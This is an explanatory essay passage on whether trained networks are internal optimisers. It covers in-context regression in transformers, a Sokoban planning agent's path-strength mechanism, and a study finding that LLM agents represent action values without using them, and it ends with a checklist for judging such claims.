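The worked example helps explain this failure. A step size of 0.2 was exactly right there because the squares of the inputs, 1 and 4, add up to 5. With the examples 1→2 and 3→6, the squares add up to 10, and the same step size predicts 12 for an input of 3 instead of 6. The trained layer averages over the examples but still uses one step size for all sequences. Errors on large numbers count most in training, so the step ends up too small for most sequences with smaller numbers. One step does work if every first observation has a single non-zero entry of a fixed size, because the same step size then suits every sequence.

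Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a list of ones. Training on these does not generally lead to ordinary gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it leads instead to a variant that rescales the inputs. Their theory covers only one-layer linear networks, and they cite experiments by von Oswald and colleagues as evidence that deeper networks can overcome the limits of a single step. Even in this simple case, though, whether a network runs gradient descent depends on the data.

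### Is fitting a regression pursuing a goal?

The transformers come close to meeting the three conditions. The options are all possible values of w. Gradient descent doesn't list them, but Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters for better ones. The objective is the squared error, and each step selects a value of w that should reduce it.

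However, a single step from zero doesn't need to represent the error. The formula η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q) adds up the known answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. This describes the layer completely without mentioning gradient descent. The case for an internal objective is stronger in deeper networks, where later layers improve on the result of earlier ones.

The main objection is that the transformer only makes predictions, which in these experiments have no effect on which numbers come next. In their June 2025 draft, Taufeeque and colleagues describe in-context regression as "hardly agentic behavior". An optimiser of this kind has no goal outside its input, so it could not go to the wrong place in a maze. The result shows that training can produce an optimisation procedure that nobody designed, but not that such a procedure can have a goal in the world. Von Oswald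 and colleagues call their setup a toy model and say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

### The claim about the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their work on the DRC settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They present the agent as one, with path strength as its value function. The revised paper keeps the mesa-optimizer claim and lists ways in which path strength differs from a Q function, the usual measure in reinforcement learning of the reward to expect after an action.

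If path strength is the agent's objective, it differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. In the test with a 13-square and a 7-square route, the network kept the longer one, where the six extra pushes alone would reduce its reward by 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference benign.

Short routes usually connect first, so an observer would include a preference for them in the agent's behavioural objective, although it is missing from the supposed mesa-objective. This fits the distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between the two objectives, but it also weakens the claim that the network contains an internal optimiser. If the preference for short routes can come from the way paths grow, so can the preference for routes that reach a target. A route that grows from both ends and isn't blocked by walls will tend to join a box to a target even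 if nothing in the network measures how good that outcome is.

Researchers have traced how the DRC builds a route. This makes it much less plausible that the DRC uses its extra thinking time only to compute more complicated features of the current board, which is one weaker reading of the evidence.

Another possibility is that the DRC plans but doesn't consistently maximise anything. Its failures, such as trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, don't rule out an optimiser, since it could be a poor one, but they make it harder to say which objective the agent has. A more convincing test would leave the activations unaltered and use ordinary levels where completing any valid route and earning the most reward require different moves. The agent's choices would then show whether the missing penalty affects its behaviour.

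In the revised paper, Taufeeque and colleagues check whether the original network was an accident by examining four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random starting weights. All four have short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most show clear mutual suppression between directions. The researchers identified these channels with an automatic method that only partly agrees with their labels for the original network (an F1 score of 73.7% for box and player channels). In the original network, the suppression was in place after 19 million of two billion training steps. Training therefore seems to produce the mechanism early and repeatedly, whether or not it counts as an internal optimiser.

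Calling the DRC an internal optimiser is reasonable on the loose reading of the definition, but only for the routes of single boxes. On the strict reading, the objective is still missing. Taufeeque and colleagues do not claim that modern AI agents are internal optimisers. They say these agents appear to reason, but that nobody has established whether they internally optimise a goal.

### Values that do not govern choices

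A language model acting as an agent could represent how good each action is and still choose a worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this gap in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent has to reach a goal on a five-by-five map within 24 steps, but sees only the four cells next to it and those it has already observed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction.

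The agents often moved in loops. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 12.6% of Grid episodes, and in 81.2% it alternated between two actions at least once. Yet a probe could very accurately decode the observed part of the map from its activations. Luo and colleagues therefore asked whether the models, which had this information, also had an evaluation of each action.

In Grid, they defined an action's value by the length of the shortest path to the goal after taking it, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each of several products and averaged the final rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions by value and compared each probe's choice with the model's. The table shows how often each was right.

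| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

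The probe would have avoided nearly all the mistakes in Grid. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values without reliably using them, and call this value-policy dissociation.

An alternative explanation is that the probes compute the values and the models don't. The probes were trained on correct values, so they could have learned to combine facts about walls, positions or products that the models never combine. In Grid, a simple baseline rules out the easiest version of this explanation. Straight-line distance fails when the agent has to walk around an obstacle, but the probe still ranked the moves correctly. In WebShop, however, comparing a product's words with the instruction's already worked well, so the probe may be detecting a good match instead of a prediction about future reward.

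Interventions should help decide between these explanations. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices, much as some probes in Sokoban could decode a move but barely influence it. Luo and colleagues then learned how the activations change when an action's value changes, for example when a neighbouring cell is blocked instead of free. Adding this change shifted the choices more consistently, especially in later layers. When they used the probe to select an action and the learned change to steer the model towards it, Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

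The gain shows that the activations contain information that could improve the agent's decisions, but it doesn't prove that the models choose by value when no change is applied. A change learned from blocked and free cells may only encode that the way is blocked, which would discourage a move even in a model that doesn't evaluate anything.

The result separates the second condition for an internal optimiser from the third, because a network may contain something like a score for each option without using it to choose. Decoding a model's values may therefore not reveal its goals, because a decoded value need not be the one that determines what the model does. The models could still be optimising some other objective that the probes were not trained to find. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be very different in leading models.

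### A checklist for a claimed internal optimiser

The following questions apply the definition to a particular network. The last two go beyond the basic definition, because a network can be an optimiser without having a goal that matters outside the network.

1. Does the network represent at least two options before it chooses, and does removing one affect the choice?
2. Does it contain a score for each option, and does that score depend on the outcome the option would lead to?
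3. Does changing the score change the choice when the option itself stays the same?
4. Does the score concern events that the network's actions can influence, and not only the accuracy of a prediction?
5. Does the network pursue the same objective in situations where it conflicts with the training objective?

| Question | Sokoban agent | Chess network | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options | Yes, for the routes of one box | Probably, in selected positions with two good lines | Sometimes, such as two possible rhymes |
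| A score based on outcomes | Disputed; path strength may be one | Not shown for separate lines | Action values are readable, but may come from the probe |
| Choice follows the score | The strongest path survives, but nobody has changed its score separately | Not shown | Often not, in the three models tested |
| Concerns the world | Yes, if path strength counts as a score | Yes, if there is such a score | Unresolved |
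| Same objective under conflict | Tested only with routes written into the activations | Not tested | Not established |

The chess network's value head is an obvious candidate for an objective because it estimates the chances of winning from the current position. But none of the experiments shows that the network applies a similar evaluation to the end of each line before it chooses a move. The network's preference for safe play can override a winning sacrifice, but it need not be a separate objective.

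No single language model has passed both of the first two tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two rhymes active at once, while the readable action values come from Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS. An agent that writes out several options and compares them may also do much of its search in the text. Researchers would then have to apply the same tests to the written reasoning and the activations together, and check whether the reasons in the text determine the action.
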